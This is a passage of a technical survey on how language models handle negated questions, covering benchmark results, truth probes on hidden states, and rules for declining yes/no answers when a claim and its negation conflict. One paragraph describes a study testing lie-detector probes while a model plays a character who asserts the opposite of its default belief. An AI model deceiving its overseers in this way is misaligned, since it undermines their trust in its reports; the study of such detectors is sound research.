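A model can fail even when it has the facts and reads "not" correctly. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 short prompts. In one, the model reads that Savir will probably attend a party and must decide whether it is true that he might attend. Each prompt contains everything needed to answer, so a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer.

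The researchers measured each model's lean as its accuracy on questions where the answer is yes minus its accuracy on questions where the answer is no. A model that always says yes scores +1, one that always says no scores −1, and a random guesser scores 0. The small Qwen3 0.6B scored +0.84 and DeepSeek-R1 32B +0.73, while GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34 and IBM's Granite 3.2 8B −0.60. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.10) and Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) leaned in opposite directions. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance on both kinds of question. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could, so the models might do better with it on.

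Negation is not the main source of this lean. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its two accuracies, and the scores on questions without negation correlated at 0.90 with the scores on all the questions. The lean still produces failing pairs. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered yes to 98% of the questions that asked whether something was "incorrect" or "invalid". It would therefore also answer yes to the negation of almost every claim it affirmed, and the flag would mark its yes answers whether they were right or wrong.

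### How the question is worded

Hasan and colleagues phrased each question in five ways and negated each phrasing. The table gives the accuracy of all 29 models together.

| Question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that...? | 71.0% | Is it false that...? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that...? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that...? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that...? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that...? | 56.5% |
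| Is it valid to conclude that...? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that...? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that...? | 29.2% |

The five plain wordings are within four points of each other, but the negated ones differ by up to 29 points. The lowest figure, 29.2%, is far below the 50% expected by chance, so the models as a group were not just guessing. Many of them probably took "Does it not follow that...?" as a request for agreement, as an English speaker might.

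"Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" have the same literal meaning, but only the second can sound like a rhetorical question. The same goes for "invalid" and "not valid". Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. If the researchers had scored the "not" versions as requests for confirmation, Sonnet would have been right 82.5% of the time. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. The four models that did slightly better with "not" were all small.

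The study didn't test "Is it not the case that...?", but that wording has the same form as "Is it not correct that...?" and carries the same risk. "Is it false that...?" was the safest negated wording tested, though it scored 12.5 points lower than "Is it true that...?" The study also didn't test a neutral opening with the "not" in the statement, such as Li and colleagues' "Is it true that the label is not X?"

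The wording of the negated question can make a flag little or no better than flagging answers at random. On the "correct" and "valid" questions, the models got about 31% of the plain versions wrong, so random flags would have a precision of 31%. When the negated versions used "incorrect" and "invalid", the models got 48% of them wrong, which limits the flag's precision to at most 40%. With "not correct" and "not valid", they got 66% wrong, and the limit drops to 32%. These figures pool all the models, so a single model could do better or worse.

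### Controls and what they cost

A tester can add questions to help show why a pair failed, though the basic check already requires one query beyond the user's own.

| Control | Extra cost | Result that suggests a misread "not" |
|---|---|---|
| State the complement without "not" | one query per answer | the pair passes with the new wording |
| Reword the claim | one query per answer | the reworded claim gets the same answer as the claim |
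| Ask a double negation | one query per answer | its answer differs from the answer to the claim |
| Repeat both questions | two or more queries per answer | both answers stay the same, which rules out noise |
| Test negation on facts the model surely knows | a fixed set of queries for each model and wording | pairs fail on those facts |

A tester can state a claim's complement without using "not". "Is it false that...?" works for any claim, although models still do worse on it than on the plain question. If a question has a fixed list of answers, the tester can instead name the remaining ones, as Li and colleagues did with "either Y or Z". This only works if the list is complete, and the new wording can have its own effects, as it did for Qwen. If the two versions of the complement get different answers, the tester knows that the wording matters for this claim, but not which version to believe.

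Rewording a claim shows how often a model changes its answer when only the wording changes. In CRTBench, GPT-5.4-mini failed on 1.3% of the passive-voice questions and 5.4% of the flipped negations, so negation seems to cause most of its failures. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 6.0% and 3.1%. Rewording alone caused failures more often than negation did, so there is little reason to attribute its failing pairs to negation. The test requires an extra query and a check that the meaning is the same. Even in CRTBench, "Is the ground made wet?" is not quite the same question as "Is the ground wet?"

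One control is to ask the model a double negation of the claim. The correct answer is the same as for the claim, so a different answer shows that the model has trouble with negation on this item. But double negations are harder than the single negations they are meant to check. GPT-5.4-mini failed on 15.4% of them, nearly three times its rate on single negations, so the control would dismiss some flags without good reason. Passing the control also doesn't rule out the simplest misreading, in which the model overlooks the single negation. A model that ignores every "not" would read "It is not the case that cats are not mammals" as "Cats are mammals" and correctly answer yes.

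If repeating both questions gives different answers from one run to the next, the failure may be due to chance. The CRTBench and probability studies report no repeated runs, so they don't show how often answers change by chance. They mostly used a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next token each time, so chance probably explains few of their failures. Repeating the questions can't distinguish ignorance from a misread "not", because a model can make either mistake every time.

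Testing negation on facts a model surely knows is the cleanest way to separate mishandled negation from missing knowledge, because the model can then fail only by mishandling the questions. CRTBench's nested negation families come close to such a test, with base questions like "Is it true that cats are mammals?" GPT-5.4 failed half of these families without reasoning. For reasoning questions, prompts that contain all the necessary information, like those of Hasan and colleagues, would serve the same purpose.

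Suppose a model fails 5% of pairs on facts it is sure of and 12% on users' questions. If it misreads "not" equally often on both, about 5 of every 12 flags on users' questions come from misreading, and the other 7 could come from missing knowledge. If half of those 7 answers were wrong, the flag's precision would be about 29%, before counting any wrong answers that misreading flags by chance. But the assumption of equal misreading is doubtful. Yoon and colleagues found that models overlook negation more on answers they are confident about, so testing on sure facts could overstate the problem. Such tests could also understate it, because a model might lean towards yes or no mainly when it is unsure.

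A set of 200 facts takes 400 queries, however many users the system has. The tester must rerun the set for each new model, wording, readout and reasoning setting, since GPT-5.4's results changed so much with reasoning. This control gives only a rate for the whole model, so the tester can't use it to tell why a particular pair failed.

Correcting a model's lean toward one answer needs a different fix. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Zihao Zhao and others that measures the model's preference for each answer on an input without content, then divides that preference out of its answer probabilities. This takes only a few queries, but it requires access to those probabilities, and the evidence for it comes from older models.

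Running the first four controls on every answer would take five extra queries, or seven in total with the claim and its negation. If a tester ran them only when a pair failed, and 12% of pairs failed, the average would be 0.6 extra queries per answer, for a total of 2.6. But the tester would not learn how often the controls also fail on pairs that pass the check, and so could not tell whether a failed control is unusual.

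## Whether hidden states treat a claim and its negation as opposites

A model that answers yes to both a claim and its negation may still encode internally which of the two is true. If so, the contradiction comes from how the model processed the question or produced its answer, not from a missing fact. Researchers look for this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's hidden states, or activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer calculates for each token.

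### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without using any known answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the same rule as the negation check:

1. Write out a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
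3. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply learn to recognise the final word.
4. Have the probe turn each hidden state into a probability that the text is true, by taking a weighted sum of its numbers and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. Call the two probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
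5. Adjust the weights to minimise (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over all the questions.
6. Answer yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The first term in step 5 is the square of the negation violation. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to every claim and its negation, which would be uninformative, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

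| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the training doesn't distinguish a probe from its exact opposite. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both as trained and with its answers flipped, and kept the higher accuracy.

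Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after correcting for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained on known answers reached 83.7%. The models are all from 2022 or earlier, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

In an experiment directly relevant to failed checks, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after) when it used hidden states from the part of the model that reads the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used those from the part that writes the output. The model therefore seems to have kept information that its answers no longer reflected. However, the added questions had little effect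 on most of the other models, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrongly answered ones. UnifiedQA may simply have become less accurate because the prompt was unusual.

The two texts in a CCS pair differ only in their final word, so the method doesn't show how a model handles a sentence containing "not".

### Other features that satisfy the rule

CCS relies on the assumption that few features of a model's hidden states other than truth would obey the complement rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can obey it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, although the probe would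 have nothing to do with truth.

They also proved that swapping a probe's two probabilities on selected questions can give it any other pattern of answers without changing its loss. The proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Similarly, reversing both of a model's answers to a single pair doesn't change the result of a negation check.

The proofs don't show that training would produce such a probe, because a weighted sum may not be able to express every property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The CCS probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

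In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes might be detecting only whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs.

The complement rule may not contribute much to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% without the rule, by finding the direction in which the differences between paired hidden states vary most, compared with 71.2% for CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem in terms of step 3 above. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the probe finds the next most prominent one, which may not be truth.

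When a CCS probe's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to one, this is weak evidence that the model encodes the fact, because experimenters train the probe to produce such sums. Only the probe's accuracy on questions with known answers can show whether it distinguishes true claims from false ones.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Training a probe on known answers avoids the problem of unknowingly finding the wrong feature, but the probe may still fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA 30B, using labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. A probe trained on the last layer correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements it had not seen in training, but only 40.8% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About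 half of the statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

The two accuracies also limit how consistent the probe could be. If they apply to the same facts, the probe gets 17.4% of the claims and 59.2% of the negations wrong. Even if every wrong claim also has a wrong negation, 41.8% of the pairs contain exactly one error. The probe would therefore fail a negation check on at least that share of pairs, which is about as often as Qwen's first-token answers did in Li and colleagues' study.

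Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions in the hidden states that together separate true statements from false ones. Along the general truth direction, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. The table gives a simplified example in which every score is +1 or −1.

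| Statement | General truth score | Polarity-sensitive score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements does not teach it to separate the two scores, so it will use a mixture of both. In this example, the sum separates true from false perfectly for affirmative statements and not at all for negated ones. If the probe gives the polarity-sensitive score more weight, it rates false negations above true ones and does worse than chance, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did.

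Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves much of the problem. In Llama 3 8B, the general truth direction separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models with up to 27 billion parameters.

On topics that were not in the training data, their own classifier was right on 93.9% of statements, and an ordinary probe trained on the same labels was right on 94.6%. CCS, which they trained without labels on pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, was right on 84.8%, and its accuracy varied much more between training runs. CCS can therefore work on real complement pairs, but less reliably than a probe trained with labels.

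The statements were mostly simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different cut-offs, so a single cut-off could put a claim and its negation on the same side. The paper leaves open whether changing these directions would change what the model says. A probe can find information in the hidden states that the model never uses for its answer.

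### More capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute that the probes caused the earlier failures. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements only and tested them on the negations of those statements, for six topics and eight Llama models.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
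| Llama 2 13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

From the Llama 2 13B chat model onwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the models, whose hidden states did not represent truth consistently across negation. As a control, they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, and the probes' AUROC on affirmative statements about animals dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the signal.

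However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass on all six topics while doing only slightly better than guessing. Their results also don't contradict Bürger and colleagues, who found a general truth direction in Llama 2 13B by training on both affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will carry over to negated ones if the general truth score outweighs the polarity-sensitive one. This may be more common in capable models, though Bao and colleagues didn't measure it that way.

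### How a correct "not" gets lost before the answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some clashes arise late in the model. The study gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models scored the right word above a wrong one on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

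Adding the negation still moved the models' scores towards the right answer to the negated prompt in 95% to 98% of the pairs, but often by too little to put it ahead. For example, if "bird" leads that answer by 5 points in the affirmative prompt and by 3 in the negated one, the model still gives the wrong word.

Zhou and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 8B. Within the first few layers, the model copies information about "not" to the word it negates. Around layer 14, it combines the two into something close to an opposite, so that "not a gas" favours "solid". Around layer 17, other components push the answer towards the word that fits the affirmative prompt. Zhou and colleagues call these shortcuts and think the models acquire them early in training.

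When Zhou and colleagues cut off the late components that bring in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. Llama 3.1 went from 50.5% to 67.8%. They attribute the models' poor accuracy to these shortcuts, but cutting them off removed only 18% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model, which leaves most of the errors unexplained. Those figures are for the best cut-off point in each model, which they appear to have chosen on the same prompts. The test used sentences to complete, so the share could differ for yes/no questions.

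### Treating "not" as one more word

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) argue that contradictions follow from how language models assign probabilities. A model divides a total probability of one among all the texts that could come next. It might give "It is raining" 0.02, "It is not raining" 0.01, and unrelated sentences the other 0.97. One of the two statements must be true, so their probabilities should sum to one, but they sum to 0.03. The word "not" enters the calculation like any other word, and nothing makes the negation's probability equal one minus the claim's.

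This proof is about the probabilities of sentences, so it doesn't show that a model must fail a check on yes/no answers. A model could still give yes a probability of 0.9 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation. The proof explains why coherence isn't guaranteed, but not how often models are incoherent. The results of Zhou and colleagues also suggest that models learn to combine "not" with the word it negates, even though the architecture has no special rule for doing so.

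Asher and Bhar propose treating negation as an operation, in which the system calculates the probability of the claim without the "not" and subtracts it from one. They report accuracy gains of 13% and 91% on two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If a yes/no system worked this way, every complement pair would pass the check, because the system would derive its answer to the negation from its answer to the claim. Its wrong answers to claims would stay wrong, and the check would no longer flag any of them.

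### What a probe can add to a failed check

If a reliable probe rates a claim as false and its negation as true, but the model says yes to both, the model probably represents the fact correctly and the contradiction arose when it produced its answers. Its yes to the claim is still wrong. Tracing the contradiction to the output stage therefore doesn't make a flagged answer safe to trust, particularly if the model tends to say yes.

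A probe's average accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on failed pairs. A probe that is right on 94% of 1,000 claims makes 60 errors. If 120 of those claims are in failed pairs and all 60 errors fall among them, the probe is right on only half of the claims whose answers it is supposed to explain. This could happen if the claims that the model answers inconsistently are also the ones its hidden states represent poorly.

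The choice of test questions can hide this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether eight earlier probes can recover a model's "default belief", the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant, while the model plays a character who holds the opposite view. The test drops every question on which the default answer is wrong. That makes sense for detecting lies, but those are the questions a flag for wrong answers has to catch.

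None of these experiments shows how often the model's answer to a claim was wrong when its answers to the claim and its complement contradicted each other. A probe could show how many of the flagged errors were on facts encoded in the model's hidden states, but it requires access to those states, which companies rarely give to users of their commercial models.

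## Using the check to decide when to decline a yes/no question

A system that runs the negation check on its own answers can decline a question when the pair of answers fails the check. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a selector returns the model's answer only if an uncertainty score is below a cut-off. A negation check can supply that score in several ways, and the choice affects which answers are withheld.

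### Three rules and their cost

Let p be the model's probability of yes for the claim and q its probability of yes for the negation. The simplest rule declines on any same-side pair:

1. Ask the model about the claim and, in a separate request, about its negation.
2. If the two answers differ, return the answer to the claim.
3. If they match, decline.

Another rule declines when the negation violation is too large:

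1. Ask both questions and read off p and q.
2. Calculate |p + q − 1|.
3. If the result is at or below a threshold, return the answer to the claim. Otherwise decline.

A system can also combine both readings and answer only with a margin:

1. Ask both questions and read off p and q.
2. Average p with 1 − q, which is the claim's probability according to the negated question. Call the average m.
3. Answer yes if m is at least 0.5 plus the margin, and no if m is at most 0.5 minus the margin. Otherwise decline.

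Each rule takes two queries per question instead of one, but the two can run at the same time, so the user does not have to wait twice as long.

The table applies the rules to five pairs, with a violation threshold of 0.10 and a margin of 0.10.

| p | q | Same-side rule | Violation rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | yes | yes | yes (m = 0.89) |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | yes | decline | yes (m = 0.75) |
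| 0.05 | 0.45 | decline | decline | no (m = 0.30) |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | decline | yes | decline (m = 0.505) |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | yes | decline (m = 0.55) |

Under the violation rule, the system answers the last two questions even though the model barely leans either way, because the rule measures only whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. Under the margin rule, it answers the question in the third row even though the model said no twice, because the no to the claim was much firmer. A system that required both a small violation and a clear margin would answer only the first question.

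The margin rule also lets the negated question change the answer, which is risky if the model handles negation badly. In Paleka and colleagues' experiment, averaging in the negation made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, judging both a claim and its negation for each. It gets 150 claims and 200 negations wrong, including both in 90 pairs, so it gets only the claim wrong in 60 pairs and only the negation wrong in 110. The same-side rule declines those 170 questions and answers the other 830, a coverage of 83%. Of the 830 answers, 90 are wrong, so the selective risk is 10.8%, compared with 15% if the model answered every question.

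| Policy | Questions answered | Wrong answers returned | Right answers withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 15.0% |
| Decline 170 at random | 830 | about 125 | about 145 | 15.0% |
| Same-side rule | 830 | 90 | 110 | 10.8% |
| Decline the 170 least confident answers | 830 | 80 | 100 | 9.6% |

If 70 of the 170 least confident answers are wrong, as assumed in the last row, declining on low confidence would work better than using the negation check and would need half as many queries. An operator should therefore compare the check with declining on low confidence as well as with declining at random.

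The rule withholds 110 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Declining at random would need a ratio of about 5.7. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that no single score can settle whether the rule is worth using, because any such score has to assign a value to declining. The paper keeps coverage and risk separate and compares methods by their risk at the same coverage, as the table does.

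### Few contradictions and few answers

A rule of this kind can make a model look consistent by having it decline almost every question. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested four small models on 204 items from FOLIO, a set of logic problems. Each item has premises and a conclusion that is true, false or undetermined given those premises. They asked each model whether the premises entail the conclusion, then asked the same question about the conclusion's negation, and read the probabilities from the first token of each answer.

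Their system answers "true" if p is at least 0.60 and exceeds q by at least 0.10, "false" if q is at least 0.60 and exceeds p by at least 0.10, and "uncertain" otherwise, which counts as declining. Since p exceeds q by at least 0.10 exactly when m is at least 0.55, this is a margin rule with an added minimum of 0.60 for the larger of p and q.

The violation count includes only cases where p + q exceeds one, so a model that says no to everything has no violations. The table therefore also gives the average absolute difference between p + q and one, calculated from the reported averages as twice the mean excess over one minus (mean sum − 1).

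| Model | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers | Mean p + q | Mean excess over one | Mean distance from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 41.7% | 56.5% | 1.164 | 0.195 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.9% | 50.8% | 0.674 | 0.166 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.4% | 80.0% | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.94 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 79.4% | 34.6% | 1.698 | 0.698 | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5 3B has the smallest mean excess, but the rule answers only 15 of the 204 items. It gets 12 right, and with so few items the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 55% to 93%. TinyLlama answers most items, but its probabilities sum to more than one on every item, and its accuracy is about that of random guessing among three labels.

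Qwen2.5 3B's probabilities of yes to the two questions add up to only 0.115 on average, so it usually gave a firm no to both. The decision rule turned those answers into "uncertain", which Mohammad and Hasan describe as abstaining. Measured by how far the sum is from one, Qwen2.5 3B is the least consistent of the four models.

That doesn't make those answers wrong, because the two questions are not strict complements. About a third of the conclusions are undetermined, and for those the correct answer to both questions is no. A perfect reasoner would therefore have a mean distance from one of about a third, which is worse than Phi-2's 0.23. A tester can't use either measure to identify the wrong answers on a set like this.

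Qwen2.5 3B's high accuracy also comes mostly from its low coverage. Mohammad and Hasan tried eight pairs of cut-offs, and stricter ones reduced coverage and raised accuracy for every model. Phi-2 answered 13.7% of items at the strictest setting and got 75.0% of them right, while Qwen2.5 3B answered 13.2% at the loosest and got 70.4% right. Given the small number of items, the two models are about equally accurate at this coverage. TinyLlama still answered 59.8% of items at the strictest setting and got only 37.7% right, so its confidence was nearly useless for deciding when to decline.

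The paper's figures don't fully agree. Its breakdown by label implies that Qwen2.5 3B answered 12 items instead of 15, and the largest violation it reports for that model is too small to give a mean of 0.025. The models are far smaller than current commercial ones. Mohammad and Hasan later added Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 39.6% of items and got 53.8% of those right.

### Settling the answer instead of declining

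When one question of a pair gets a clear answer and the other does not, a system can use the clear one instead of declining. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, do this for questions whose answer can be true, false or unknown. Their procedure is:

1. Ask the model to label the claim and, separately, its negation.
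2. If one label is "true" and the other "false", return the claim's label.
3. If either label is "unknown", ask about that statement again, and have the model name the missing fact if it still chooses "unknown".
4. If one label is still "unknown" and the other is not, derive the claim's label from the clear one. For example, if the negation is true, the claim is false.
5. If both are still "unknown", ask for each statement whether the premises entail it, yes or no. Settle the claim only if exactly one answer is yes.
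6. If both labels are "true" or both are "false", ask the model to choose between the two consistent readings.

The method takes two to six calls per question. On FOLIO's 204 validation items, it averaged 4.4 calls with GPT-5.2 and 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares it with a single call to the same model, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5.2, one call | GPT-5.2, full method | Sonnet 4.5, one call | Sonnet 4.5, full method |
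|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, of 204 | 130 (63.7%) | 139 (68.1%) | 86 (42.2%) | 100 (49.0%) |
| Items labelled true or false | 87 | 94 | 50 | 84 |
| Accuracy on those items | 79.3% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Determined items left "unknown", of 135 | 56 | 49 | 98 | 72 |
| Undetermined items wrongly settled, of 69 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4) and by 6.8 points for Sonnet 4.5 (95% interval 3.4 to 10.3). GPT-5.2 gave more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Sonnet 4.5 gave 34 more answers, 22 right and 12 wrong. The correct answer was "unknown" for 8 of those 12. Sonnet 4.5's error rate among answered items barely changed, but a user would have seen 32 wrong answers instead of 20. An operator who considers wrong answers worse than missing ones might prefer to decline at step 4.

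The gains also took many extra calls, about 76 for each additional correct label with GPT-5.2 and 57 with Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with asking the same question four or five times, so part of the gain may come from the extra calls rather than the negation. They gave the models logical formulas instead of ordinary sentences and marked the negation with an explicit "NOT:". That avoids much of the trouble models have with "not", so the method might do worse on users' questions. They also told the models not to answer "unknown" merely because they were unsure, but Sonnet 4.5 still chose it for 75.5% of items on a single call.

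A system with a search tool can search before it declines. Wang and colleagues' fact-checker scores consistency using reasons for and against a claim. When the model is both uncertain and inconsistent, the fact-checker runs a broad search. When the model is uncertain but consistent, the fact-checker has it work out what information it lacks and search for that. A system could use a negation check to route questions in the same way, and decline only if the search finds nothing.

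### Setting a threshold on labelled questions

Suppose an operator wants at most 10% of the returned answers to be wrong. It isn't enough to pick a threshold that gave a 10% error rate on a test set, because the test questions may have been easier than usual by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety allowance for this:

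1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the model on a set of labelled questions, and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer is right.
3. For each threshold, count the n answers it would return and the w of those that are wrong.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, w/n + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n), where δ is the chance the operator accepts that the guarantee fails.
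5. Use the largest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If none qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

They also derive a tighter bound directly from the binomial distribution. The invented example below uses the negation violation as the score, with 1,000 labelled questions, three candidate thresholds and a δ of 5%.

| Threshold | Answers returned | Wrong | Observed error rate | Simple bound | Binomial bound |
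|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.10 | 700 | 42 | 6.0% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.20 | 850 | 85 | 10.0% | 14.9% | 12.4% |

With a target error rate of 10%, the simple bound allows only the threshold of 0.05, so the system answers half the questions. The binomial bound allows 0.10, which raises coverage to 70%. A threshold of 0.20 met the target exactly on the labelled questions, but neither bound allows it. With more labelled questions, the margin for sampling error shrinks and the system can answer a larger share of questions.

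With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold keeps the true error rate at or below the target. This guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones and that the model and its settings stay fixed.

Dong and Shinnou tested this on seven models and two question sets, randomly splitting each set into labelled and test questions 100 times. Their score was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers vary. They did not try a negation check, although the method would work with any score. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, with a 10% target and the binomial bound, returned answers had an average error rate of 7.1% to 9.2% wherever the method found a threshold. Coverage ranged from 13% for Vicuna 13B to 87% for Qwen2.5 14B. For Vicuna 7B, the method found no threshold in 66 of the 100 splits.

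With a 5% target, the method found a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. If a target is barely achievable, a threshold probably qualifies mainly when the labelled questions happen to be easy. The experiments also used δ where the proof requires δ/K, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that misses the errors. In the example with 1,000 questions, 90 wrong answers belong to pairs that look consistent. If those pairs also have small violations, a lower threshold would withhold right answers and still return the 90 wrong ones. A target of 5% might then be impossible to meet.

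### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold fitted to one readout or wording can be useless for another, because the scores shift. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, the same violation threshold would have flagged more than five times as many of Qwen's first-token answers as of its stated answers. The shares of wrong answers above and below the threshold will generally change too, and the guarantee no longer applies.

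Small changes in wording can change coverage. Mohammad and Hasan kept the cut-offs fixed at 0.60 and 0.10 and replaced the answers "YES" and "NO" with "True" and "False". Phi-2's coverage fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. With "Entailed" and "Refuted", it fell to 33.8%. They don't report accuracy for the new wordings, so the effect on selective risk is unclear.

The wording of the negated question can do more damage. Hasan and colleagues note that some negated questions sound like requests for agreement. Suppose the violation threshold is 0.10, and a new wording raises q by 0.15 on every question without changing the model's answers to the original claims. A pair of 0.90 and 0.10 becomes 0.90 and 0.25, so the system starts declining a question it used to answer. A pair of 0.70 and 0.15 becomes 0.70 and 0.30, so the system starts answering a question it used to decline.

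Thresholds don't transfer between models either. Raw confidence levels differ between language models, as *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) notes, so comparing them requires calibration or a baseline for each model. An operator therefore has to refit the threshold on labelled questions after any change to the model, readout or wording.

Adding an "unknown" option to the prompt can substantially lower accuracy. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models 1,000 true/false logic questions, all with a definite answer. The paper's 2026 revision tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut their average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, to 59.5%, and they chose it for 34.5% of the questions. They chose an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", almost as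 often when it replaced "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

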